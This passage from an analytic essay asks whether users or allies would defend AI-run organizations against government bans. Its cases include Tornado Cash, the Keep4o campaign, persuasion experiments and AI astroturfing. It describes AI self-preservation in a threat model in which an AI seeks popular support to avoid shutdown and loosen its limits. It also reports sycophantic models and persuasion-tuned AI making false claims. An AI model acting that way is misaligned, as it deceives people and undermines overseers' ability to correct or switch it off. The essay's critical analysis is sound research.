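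An AI-run organization could also hire people, partly for political reasons. Creating 20 jobs in each of 40 closely contested congressional districts, at $60,000 per job, would cost $48 million a year, about a quarter of what the Proposition 22 campaign cost. The employees might do useful work, like the attendants at Andon Market. They would also see how the organization behaved and could report it to regulators. But the threat of losing 20 jobs would not worry anyone politically in a district of 760,000 people, and the employees would have no reason to defend the organization once it stopped paying them.

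An organization can have some influence without supporters. In the congressional survey, 49% of staffers rated businesses' help with research and drafting as very or extremely useful, compared with 30% for letters from employees. An AI-run organization could offer plenty of research, but that would do little to sway a legislator who understood the research and feared losing her seat.

### Who defended Tornado Cash?

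Tornado Cash is a more extreme case than a company with a small staff, because its core software has no owner or employees. It hides the movement of cryptocurrency, which is normally visible because public ledgers record every transfer. A user deposits coins in a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a different account. If enough people use the pool, an observer cannot match deposits to withdrawals. The developers gave up their power to change the core software in 2020, in a procedure that involved more than 1,100 people.

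In August 2022 the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Americans could no longer legally use it. Six users sued, and at least some had sympathetic reasons for wanting privacy. One had donated to Ukraine and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Another had learned that someone had linked his cryptocurrency transactions to his physical address.

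Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, helped to organize the lawsuit over the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash and paid for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Backs Suit to Lift US Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2022). Two of the six plaintiffs worked for Coinbase, according to Fortune's *Coinbase employees and Ethereum backers sue U.S. Treasury over Tornado Cash sanctions* (2022). The company did not run Tornado Cash, and DL News reported that its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said others were facing the brunt of the damage. But Coinbase's business depends on what the government lets people do with cryptocurrency. Armstrong said the company had a responsibility to "defend the crypto industry", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Backs Suit Against Treasury Over Tornado Cash Sanctions*.

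The users lost in the trial court but won on appeal in November 2024. The law allows the president to block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) held that property must be something a person can own. Nobody can own the programs at the core of Tornado Cash, because nobody can alter them, remove them or stop others from using them. The programs kept working throughout the sanctions. The court did not need to decide whether Tornado Cash counted as an organization, and the users had not appealed their loss on free speech.

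The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash on March 21, 2025, according to the *Notice* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2025) it filed with the court. The plaintiffs still wanted a ruling in case the government reimposed them. According to *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* (Keely, 2025), the judge permanently barred the department from enforcing the sanctions.

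This looks much more like a human-run company organizing users than users defending an ownerless system on their own. The users had real grievances, and a lawsuit needs plaintiffs whom the government has harmed. But Coinbase supplied the money, much of the organization and, from its own staff, a third of the plaintiffs. TikTok similarly paid the legal costs of creators who sued over the American ban, though TikTok was defending itself. An ownerless system depends on a company with money sharing its interests.

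The people with a financial stake in Tornado Cash were not much of a constituency either. Holders of its TORN token had to register their tokens before they could vote on some of the project's optional features and collect a share of certain fees. Willett notes that most holders had never registered.

The victory would also be hard for most AI-run organizations to copy, because a business that rents servers, holds a bank account and signs contracts has plenty of property for the government to block. The number of people who use the software doesn't affect how a court interprets the word "property" in a statute. The ruling also didn't protect the people behind Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on two more serious charges.

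### Workers, rivals and a wary public

The workers an AI-run organization doesn't need may work for its competitors, and they have good reason to want it banned. If an AI-run insurer threatens to put a human-run one out of business, the human-run insurer can ask its staff to write to Congress about layoffs. Those are the letters that congressional staffers took most seriously where jobs were scarce.

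Workers who fear automation can have influence well beyond their numbers. About 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automated cranes. That December, President-elect Donald Trump sided with them against automation, and the contract they signed the next year limits it. Unlike most workers, they could stop ships from unloading. The Teamsters union has had less success opposing driverless trucks. California's legislature twice passed union-backed bills to require a human in heavy autonomous trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

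Displaced workers are also less likely to organize if they don't know who displaced them. When a port installs automated cranes, the dockworkers know whose decision threatens their jobs. But if an online AI-run business takes a few customers from each of 5,000 small firms, some of those firms will hire one person fewer, and the people who would have been hired won't organize against the business because they are unlikely to know it affected them.

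Competing firms are easier to identify. Car dealers fought Tesla over the right to sell directly to buyers. The United States has about 17,000 franchised dealers, or 39 for every congressional district, and they employ more than a million people. Tesla still won that right in several states. Rivals may also lose interest in a ban if they can join the business they were fighting. In 2022, after years of conflict, Uber agreed to list New York's yellow taxis in its app. A human-run insurer that planned to replace its own staff with AI would probably want rules that slowed its competitor for a while rather than a ban that would later apply to itself.

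Thelen argues that unions have been an important check on platform companies in other rich democracies, where many consumers belong to unions. American consumers are easier to recruit against workers because unions are weak. According to Hertel-Fernandez, only about 6% of private-sector employees had a union in 2016. On this view, an AI-run organization would find it easier to win over the public in the United States than in Denmark.

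Many Americans use AI without approving of it. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 62% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. But 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In another Pew survey, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Platform power depends on goodwill as well as reliance, so people who rely on AI services without liking them may want the state to watch those services closely.

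These surveys asked about AI in general, but people can feel differently about a service they use every day. Similarly, voters have disapproved of Congress for decades but still re-elect most of its members.

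## Do people who depend on AI systems act to defend them?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back within days. In February 2026 OpenAI retired it again. Users posted even more about it than they had in August, but the company did not reverse its decision.

The Keep4o campaign, named after its hashtag, is the best-documented case of people organizing to defend an AI system, but they were defending it against the company that made it. No government had tried to ban GPT-4o, so the campaign is only indirect evidence about how users would respond to a ban.

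### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many people liked its warmth, which could turn into flattery. OpenAI withdrew one update in April 2025 because the model had started agreeing with almost anything. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Most users had no warning that they were about to lose GPT-4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman soon restored the old model, though only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

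That was the campaign's only victory, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of Keep4o by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT was passing emotional conversations to a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. They started another petition, but OpenAI explained that the rerouting was a safety measure and continued it.

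On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. Some canceled their subscriptions, and others filled the comments on a Sam Altman livestream. Two weeks after the retirement, about thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters.

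Their demands gradually became more modest. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organization asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. Failing that, it asked OpenAI to promise not to delete them. By October 2026 the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded.

### Why did only the first protest succeed?

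In August 2025 most ChatGPT users were using GPT-4o, the default model, and few had ever switched away from it. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers on a given day used a reasoning model, the main alternative at the time, according to Altman's figures quoted in Willison (2025).

Six months later, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to PYMNTS, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. 0.1% of them would be about 800,000 people, or fewer if OpenAI meant 0.1% of its daily users. The petition's signatures amount to 3% of 800,000, and some date from before the first removal.

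Even 800,000 people would not have much electoral power. If they all lived in the United States and were spread evenly, each congressional district would have about 1,840. The legislator in the earlier example, who won by 8,000 votes, would keep her seat even if all of the roughly 1,840 in her district switched to her opponent.

Campaigners objected to the 0.1% figure because ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically. Subscribers had to switch back by hand, and free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. OpenAI had therefore reduced GPT-4o's use before citing its low use as a reason to retire it. The figure doesn't measure how many people would have preferred GPT-4o if it had still been the default. But people who switch back every day are more likely than most to join a protest, so 0.1% may be a fair guide to the size of the potential campaign.

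Other things had also changed by February. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice and had released newer models with adjustable warmth. It said it had restored GPT-4o partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their work. The most determined users had other ways to reach the model. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and software developers could still pay for direct access.

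GPT-4o had also become a legal risk. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits in November, alleging that the model manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits when it announced the model's retirement, but they were a good reason not to reverse the decision.

Nobody can say which of these mattered most. The amount of protest did not decide the outcome, since Wu found that posts peaked around the second removal. OpenAI could also check its records to see how many people used the model. A legislator who received the same complaints would have no such records and might easily overestimate how many voters cared.

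Some users also became attached to models released after GPT-4o. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some users called the decision painful and said the replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

### Tools and companions

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) identifies two main reasons people defended GPT-4o. One was instrumental dependency, meaning they had built their work or daily tasks around the model. One user, who described the model as a partner in a creative business, said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. The other reason was relational attachment, an emotional bond with a particular AI system that the user experiences as a relationship. A user who had named their companion Rui wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

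Lai collected 1,482 English posts that used the #keep4o hashtag on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and coded it for relational attachment and instrumental dependency. About 27% expressed attachment and 13% dependency, including 6% that expressed both. These shares are rough because the paper is inconsistent about which of the two groups includes its code for one-sided emotional bonds. Most of the posts expressed neither.

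The distinction matters politically because the two groups have different alternatives. A person who uses a chatbot to write invoices can switch to a competitor and will probably adjust within a few weeks, but someone who believes that a companion exists only in one model sees no substitute. Earlier cases suggest that people fight hardest for products they can't replace, as dieters did for saccharin once cyclamate was gone. Lai makes a similar point using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Users who felt they could not take their companion elsewhere could only complain.

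A replacement may not satisfy these users even if it performs just as well. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each. An automated judge scored the 2,100 replies. All three models averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The newest model was better at detecting when a user was in danger but more likely to give risky advice.

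Keeman and Keeman's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that users mistook a change in safety behavior for a loss of empathy. They tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, rather than the ones that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers, and the scores were so close to the maximum that differences had little room to appear. A scripted conversation also can't reproduce a year of shared jokes. If anything, the result suggests that people become attached to a familiar manner as well as to good treatment.

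Lai also looked at why private disappointment became a public demand. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. The link may be partly due to vocabulary, since words like "forced" are already close to a complaint about rights. Posts about lost choice were not much more likely to express grief. If this pattern holds, a government ban might give users who merely liked a service a principle to defend, because a ban openly takes away their choice.

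### What the hashtag can and cannot measure

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined each category and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the posts were about, to sort the posts. About 93% were clear enough to classify.

Of those posts, 10.9% were mainly about collective action, such as sharing petitions or organizing supporters. Larger shares were mainly about OpenAI's conduct (15.3%) and the user's own experiences with the model (14.9%). Only 2.3% were mainly about switching to something else, but this may understate how many users were willing to switch, since people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

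The 10.9% is a share of posts, so it doesn't measure what share of GPT-4o's users took part in the campaign. People may post about a petition without signing it, or sign it without posting. The accounts Wu studied averaged almost ten posts each, and in Lai's sample, ten of the 381 accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Hardly anyone who was glad to see GPT-4o go would have used the hashtag.

The sorting of posts is also uncertain. Wu has published only early accuracy checks, in which one person and five AI models classified the same 200 posts. They agreed reasonably well about users' reasons for wanting GPT-4o, but nobody has yet checked the categories that produced the collective action figure.

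Both studies indicate that many users were trying to influence OpenAI. Almost half of the replies in Lai's sample went to Altman or OpenAI. Wu sorted users' demands into ten categories. The most common were for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, followed by demands that it restore access. None of the categories covered requests for government action. Wu based the categories on recurring themes in the posts, so such requests were probably rare.

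Keep4o therefore differs from the platform fights Culpepper and Thelen describe, in which consumers side with a company against its regulator. GPT-4o's users loved the service but were furious with the company that ran it. An AI-run organization could face the same split. If customers are attached to a particular AI, every upgrade might turn some of the organization's warmest supporters against it, but an organization that never upgraded would fall behind its competitors.

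Like Uber's riders, the campaigners were willing to accept conditions. A petition called *Let Users Choose* proposed offering GPT-4o only to adults, perhaps for an extra fee, with users taking responsibility for their conversations.

### How many people become attached?

Few chatbot users seem to be strongly attached to the chatbots they use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate depends on how OpenAI defined heightened attachment, and signs of attachment in a conversation are hard to detect reliably.

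Experiments give a better idea of who becomes dependent. In a 2025 trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so the trial doesn't show whether heavy use made some of them lonelier or lonelier people chatted more.

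A larger set of trials, led by Hannah Rose Kirk of the UK's AI Security Institute and released in late 2025, is better evidence of cause. The researchers randomly assigned more than 3,500 people to versions of a model that differed in how strongly they tried to form a relationship with the user. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet they showed growing signs of attachment and became more likely to want AI companionship in the future. Moderate relationship-seeking produced more attachment than intense relationship-seeking. Talking to these models also changed people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious.

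Neither experiment tested whether attached users would sign a petition or change their vote. Lonely people may be especially reluctant to lose a companion, but people with few social ties are harder to organize and generally less likely to vote. An entirely online campaign suits them better than one that requires them to attend a hearing. Tens of thousands of people signed the Keep4o petition, but only about thirty came to the vigil.

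Instrumental dependency is probably much more common, since millions of people now use AI at work. Most of them could switch to a rival if a government banned one company's model. They would have far more reason to object to a ban on every model of a certain kind, because it would leave them no alternative.

### Users who campaign for AI rights

Some people have gone beyond defending a product and campaigned for the rights of AI systems. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users, mostly of GPT-4o, who came to believe they had awakened a distinct personality, or persona, in their chatbot. Cases rose sharply in April 2025, and around May these users began posting on Reddit on behalf of their personas. Many posts were long manifestos, written mostly by the chatbots, about consciousness and spirals.

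The posts often led to a project. Some users published prompts designed to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, or saved a description of their own chatbot's persona so that it could continue on another company's model. Others advocated for AI rights. Their demands were fairly consistent, and one user set them out as an "AI Bill of Rights". Lopez considers this advocacy the most acceptable of the projects because it is mostly open and honest.

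Lopez calls many of the personas parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs and get those users to spread more personas. Lopez doesn't think a persona has to intend this to be parasitic. Lopez also treats psychosis as uncommon among these users, and some cases looked harmless or even helpful.

Lopez found the cases by manually searching hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit. This is a reasonable way to discover that a phenomenon exists, but it can't show how common it is, because Lopez was looking for accounts that fit the pattern, gives no count of those that did, and could not see users who kept their personas private. The number of posts doesn't show how many people are involved either, since one person with a chatbot can produce dozens of manifestos in an afternoon. Lopez also lists apparent risk factors, including heavy cannabis use, mental illness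 and an interest in mysticism. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether these are more common among users who fit the pattern than among other people who post about similar subjects.

One reader replied that the users sounded like misguided altruists rather than victims of a parasite. If you believed that a conscious being was in trouble and that posting strange texts online would help, you would probably post them. The reader compared Lopez's approach to describing Christians as hosts of an infectious text without mentioning what they believe.

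Lopez accepted that most of these users act out of altruism and curiosity, but argued that many were also motivated by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Lopez added that the persona could be harming users even if their motives are good. Both may be right, since users can be sincere about beliefs they hold only because a chatbot kept confirming them.

Sincere altruists could oppose a legislator more persistently than ordinary customers would. A rider can take a taxi if Uber leaves, but no substitute would satisfy someone who thinks a ban would kill somebody. But these altruists would not necessarily defend an AI-run organization, because someone who believes an AI is conscious might object to a company that makes it work without pay. They would be more likely to help if the AI said it wanted to keep running the business.

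Lopez also wonders whether it was entirely luck that GPT-4o, the model behind most of the personas, inspired a successful campaign to bring it back. The account contains no evidence that the model planned the campaign, and most users had already lost access to it when they began to protest.

### Have AI users pressed governments?

Members of Keep4o have appealed to governments for help against OpenAI. #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026), from March, provides email templates in German, English and French for complaints under a European directive on digital services. In May, #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or sell access to it separately. It supported the request with a survey of 645 people, prepared for American state attorneys general. The *Complaint toolkit*, which may come from a different group, provides templates for asking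 attorneys general to investigate AI companies' use of hidden software to judge users' behavior.

It is unclear how many people sent these complaints. Uber's riders used the "de Blasio" petition to ask officials to leave the company alone, whereas these users want officials to intervene. If an AI-run organization treated attached customers badly, they could end up helping its regulator.

Italy provides a more direct test, because its privacy regulator has acted against two chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop using Italians' data. Within days the company removed erotic role-play for users around the world. Research that Lai cites found that many users felt betrayed and experienced the change as their companion's death. They mostly blamed the company, which restored the feature for existing users the following month.

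At the end of March 2023 the same regulator issued a similar order against OpenAI, which responded by closing ChatGPT to people in Italy. Many Italians looked for software to disguise their location so they could keep using it. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini criticized the order, but users do not seem to have organized a large campaign against it. ChatGPT returned after four weeks, once OpenAI had agreed to privacy and age-check measures. The chatbot was only four months old when it closed, so few people relied on it heavily for work or emotional support. A similar closure today would affect far more people who do.

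In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has asked the public to oppose the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors away from some chatbots. In *Tell Congress*, EFF warned that the bill would force chatbots to check every user's age and could apply to nearly every public chatbot, including search assistants and customer service tools. Lawmakers later narrowed it to AI companions, "following criticism", according to EFF. EFF objected on privacy and free speech grounds, so people could agree without depending on a chatbot. The narrower bill still covers AI companions, the services that people are most likely to become attached to, so the bill's critics did least for those services.

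The public also took sides in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Within days, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

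This was a striking show of support, but it is weak evidence that customers will defend an AI they depend on. Most of the people downloading Claude were new customers, so they can't have been protecting something they already relied on. Many were probably rewarding Anthropic for its position on surveillance and weapons. The government also hadn't tried to take Claude away from the public. Microsoft, which uses Claude in its own products, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. But Microsoft had a large stake and lawyers to defend it, so it did not face the collective action problem that keeps most customers quiet.

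There is no well-known case of a chatbot company using its product to ask users to contact their legislators, as TikTok did. Waymo, which runs self-driving cars, came closest when it appealed to supporters in Washington, D.C. Large AI developers seem to have relied mainly on lobbyists, and some of them or their executives have funded political groups. Chatbot companies may not have needed their users' help, since few governments have seriously threatened to take a popular chatbot away from adults.

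## Could an AI-run organization build support better than human managers can?

When Uber asked its New York riders for help in 2015, they all saw the same forecast and the same petition. An AI system could talk to each customer privately, answer objections and explain how a ban would affect them. If it already did a shopkeeper's accounts, it could point out that the ban would take effect three days before her payroll was due.

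Human callers can have conversations like this too. A million ten-minute calls at $20 an hour would cost $3.3 million in wages, less than half of what Airbnb spent on one ballot measure in San Francisco. But making them all in a single four-hour evening would take about 42,000 callers. An AI-run organization would need only enough computing power, and many of its customers would be talking to it that evening anyway.

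### How far can a conversation change someone's opinion?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the average version of the experiment, their agreement rose 9.4 points more than a control group's. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

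Tailoring the argument to the individual helped surprisingly little. Some models received the participant's own explanation of their views, and some also received details such as age and party, but no method of personalization added as much as one point. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that AI will know exactly what to say to each person. However, the models had only the answers to a short survey. An organization that does the shopkeeper's accounts knows what she would lose in a ban, and nobody has tested how persuasive an argument based on that knowledge would be.

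Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Accuracy fell under the instruction to use information. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with that instruction and 78% of the time without it. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed at first. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average version.

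The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model pushed to produce more claims may run out of accurate ones and start producing false ones. If an organization rewarded its AI for winning customers over, the AI could therefore mislead them without being asked to.

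Human managers could try to do as well by hiring talented people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with expert human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

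| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage may therefore be smaller by phone or at a public meeting, where people can't easily take in 294 words at once. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

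Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the debater study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. A legislature can take that long to pass a bill. An AI that speaks to its customers every day could keep repeating its case, but no experiment has shown whether repetition builds support or just annoys people.

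### Will customers listen?

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, but a real campaign has to attract it first. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. After two experiments with 10,417 people, they estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by the usual campaign methods. But they thought chatbot campaigns were much harder to expand, because few voters will seek out a political argument with a chatbot.

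An organization whose customers already use its AI for other things has largely solved the problem of getting their attention. The AI can bring up a ban while helping a customer with an invoice. This is probably a bigger advantage than eloquence, because a political campaign could rent an equally eloquent model but would still have to get the customer's attention.

Customers might resent political persuasion by an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a human campaigner or a chatbot contacting them for a campaign they disagreed with. It reports one penalty for trying to persuade people and another for using AI to do it. But people may object to the idea of a chatbot and still find its arguments convincing. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot identify itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to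 others, it was equally persuasive.

A warning might reduce AI persuasion more than a label does. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief warnings made people harder to persuade in two studies, with 1,992 and 1,216 participants. An organization trying to keep its customers' support is unlikely to give them such a warning.

### From agreeing to acting

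A customer who agrees that a ban is a bad idea may still do nothing about it. Experiments on elections come closer to measuring what worries a legislator. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The supplement to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, while the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points.

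These changes are small, but Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. They also note that about a third of the chatbots' effect on people's preference between the candidates remained a month later.

The legislator in the earlier example, who won by 8,000 votes, would keep her seat even if 2% of the service's 120,000 users in her district switched to her opponent. If a third of those 2,400 voters still preferred the opponent on election day, her margin would fall by 1,600. Persuasion on this scale would matter only in a very close race, or if the conversations took place just before the vote.

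However, most Americans had firm opinions about Trump and Harris, while few have any about regulating AI-run accountants. When the same researchers tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the chatbots moved support by more than ten points. Voters might respond to a proposed ban on an unfamiliar kind of company more as they did to the drug measure than to a presidential election.

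The best evidence on political action comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). AI models talked to British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The two experiments included 14,779 people in total, and the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

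The models and instructions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05, close to zero. In the second, the instruction to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

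An organization with satisfied customers is therefore in a good position, because it can ask people who already like the service to say so instead of having to convert anyone. It also doesn't matter much if their enthusiasm fades, since a signature still counts after the signer has forgotten about it. If 12,000 of the legislator's 120,000 constituents had such a conversation and it worked as well as in the second experiment, it would produce about 2,400 extra signatures.

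But signing took little effort, and the researchers did not ask anyone to telephone an official or attend a hearing. Nobody has measured whether AI can persuade people to take these more demanding steps, from which a legislator learns much more. In one test in the debater study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and the AI raised nearly 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave.

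### Real supporters and invented ones

An organization without enough supporters could invent some. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators, supposedly from constituents. Students wrote half of the emails and an AI wrote the rest. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) reports that the AI's emails received only 2% fewer responses than the students' emails. Few legislators in 2020 would have had reason to suspect that an AI had written to them.

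In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its proposals usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 in opposition, submitted through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the board rejected the proposal by 7 votes to 5.

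Agency staff had noticed that one message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written, and that several came from a single address under different people's names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and heard back from five. Two said they had sent the message, and three knew nothing about it.

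Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the share that people had not authorized could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments, since CiviClick denies using it in this campaign. Planning Magazine describes the emails as "ultimately swaying" the decision, but no one has established that. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Still, a single changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails could have mattered.

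Once officials suspected fraud, they began to question the comments rather than answer them. State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) from the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules. The agency considered a secure website for comments. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails in favor of a gas pipeline and found that the constituents named on them had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

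Invented supporters can't vote or attend a hearing, and officials who discover them have a reason to ignore real ones. AI makes this problem worse even for an honest organization. It could help 20,000 real customers write 20,000 different letters that all keep to the company's position. But once officials know this is possible, they can no longer treat variety as a sign that the senders care.

Stricter identity checks would hurt an organization with genuine customers less than one without any. If an agency required verified names and addresses, a company with a million paying customers could easily help them provide these, while a campaign that had used people's names without their consent could not.

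### The memetic cocoon argument

So far the organization has wanted support because it wants to stay in business. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online essay from 2025, considers an AI with larger ambitions. It argues that an AI unable to seize power might first try to become something that people would refuse to switch off. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person. The argument runs roughly as follows:

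1. AI systems remain at a middling level of ability for a long time. They understand history and psychology extremely well, but they can't take control by force, or would probably be caught and shut down if they tried.
2. An AI in this position needs to keep running to achieve its goals, so it wants as many people as possible to oppose its shutdown.
3. The limits on what an AI may do depend on a society's values and interests, which can change quickly.
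4. A large minority, perhaps 25% to 30% of the public, will take up fanatical new beliefs without much resistance.
5. Institutions accommodate a movement of that size because it brings them legitimacy or profit, and the upper classes follow out of conviction or self-interest.
6. The AI can therefore escape its limits without ever breaking them, because society will have chosen to relax them.

The author is "very uncertain" about this and calls the story that illustrates it highly speculative. The argument depends heavily on its first premise, because AI systems won't need a popular movement if they soon become able to improve themselves rapidly or take over infrastructure. The author replies that some people have swayed whole nations without being able to hack a power grid, so an AI could presumably gain the first ability before the second. That makes a gap between the two plausible, but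 it doesn't establish whether the gap will last two years or twenty, and a society's values seldom change much in two years.

The author acknowledges that the argument also assumes a single dominant AI, because if there were several, one could expose what another was doing. The author supposes that the most capable systems will be so expensive to run that only the largest data centers can hold them. The author adds that a legal limit on the computing power used in training would prolong the middling period, which would help the argument, but would also let many more organizations afford to build the best permitted AI, which would make a single dominant AI less likely.

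Institutions might also notice such an effort. The author replies that people notice gradual changes in belief more slowly than open threats, and that an AI could give institutions a stake in its survival. Loudoun County's reliance on tax revenue from data centers shows how such a stake can arise. The California heater dispute is a more mixed precedent, because staff noticed something strange but couldn't establish who had written the letters.

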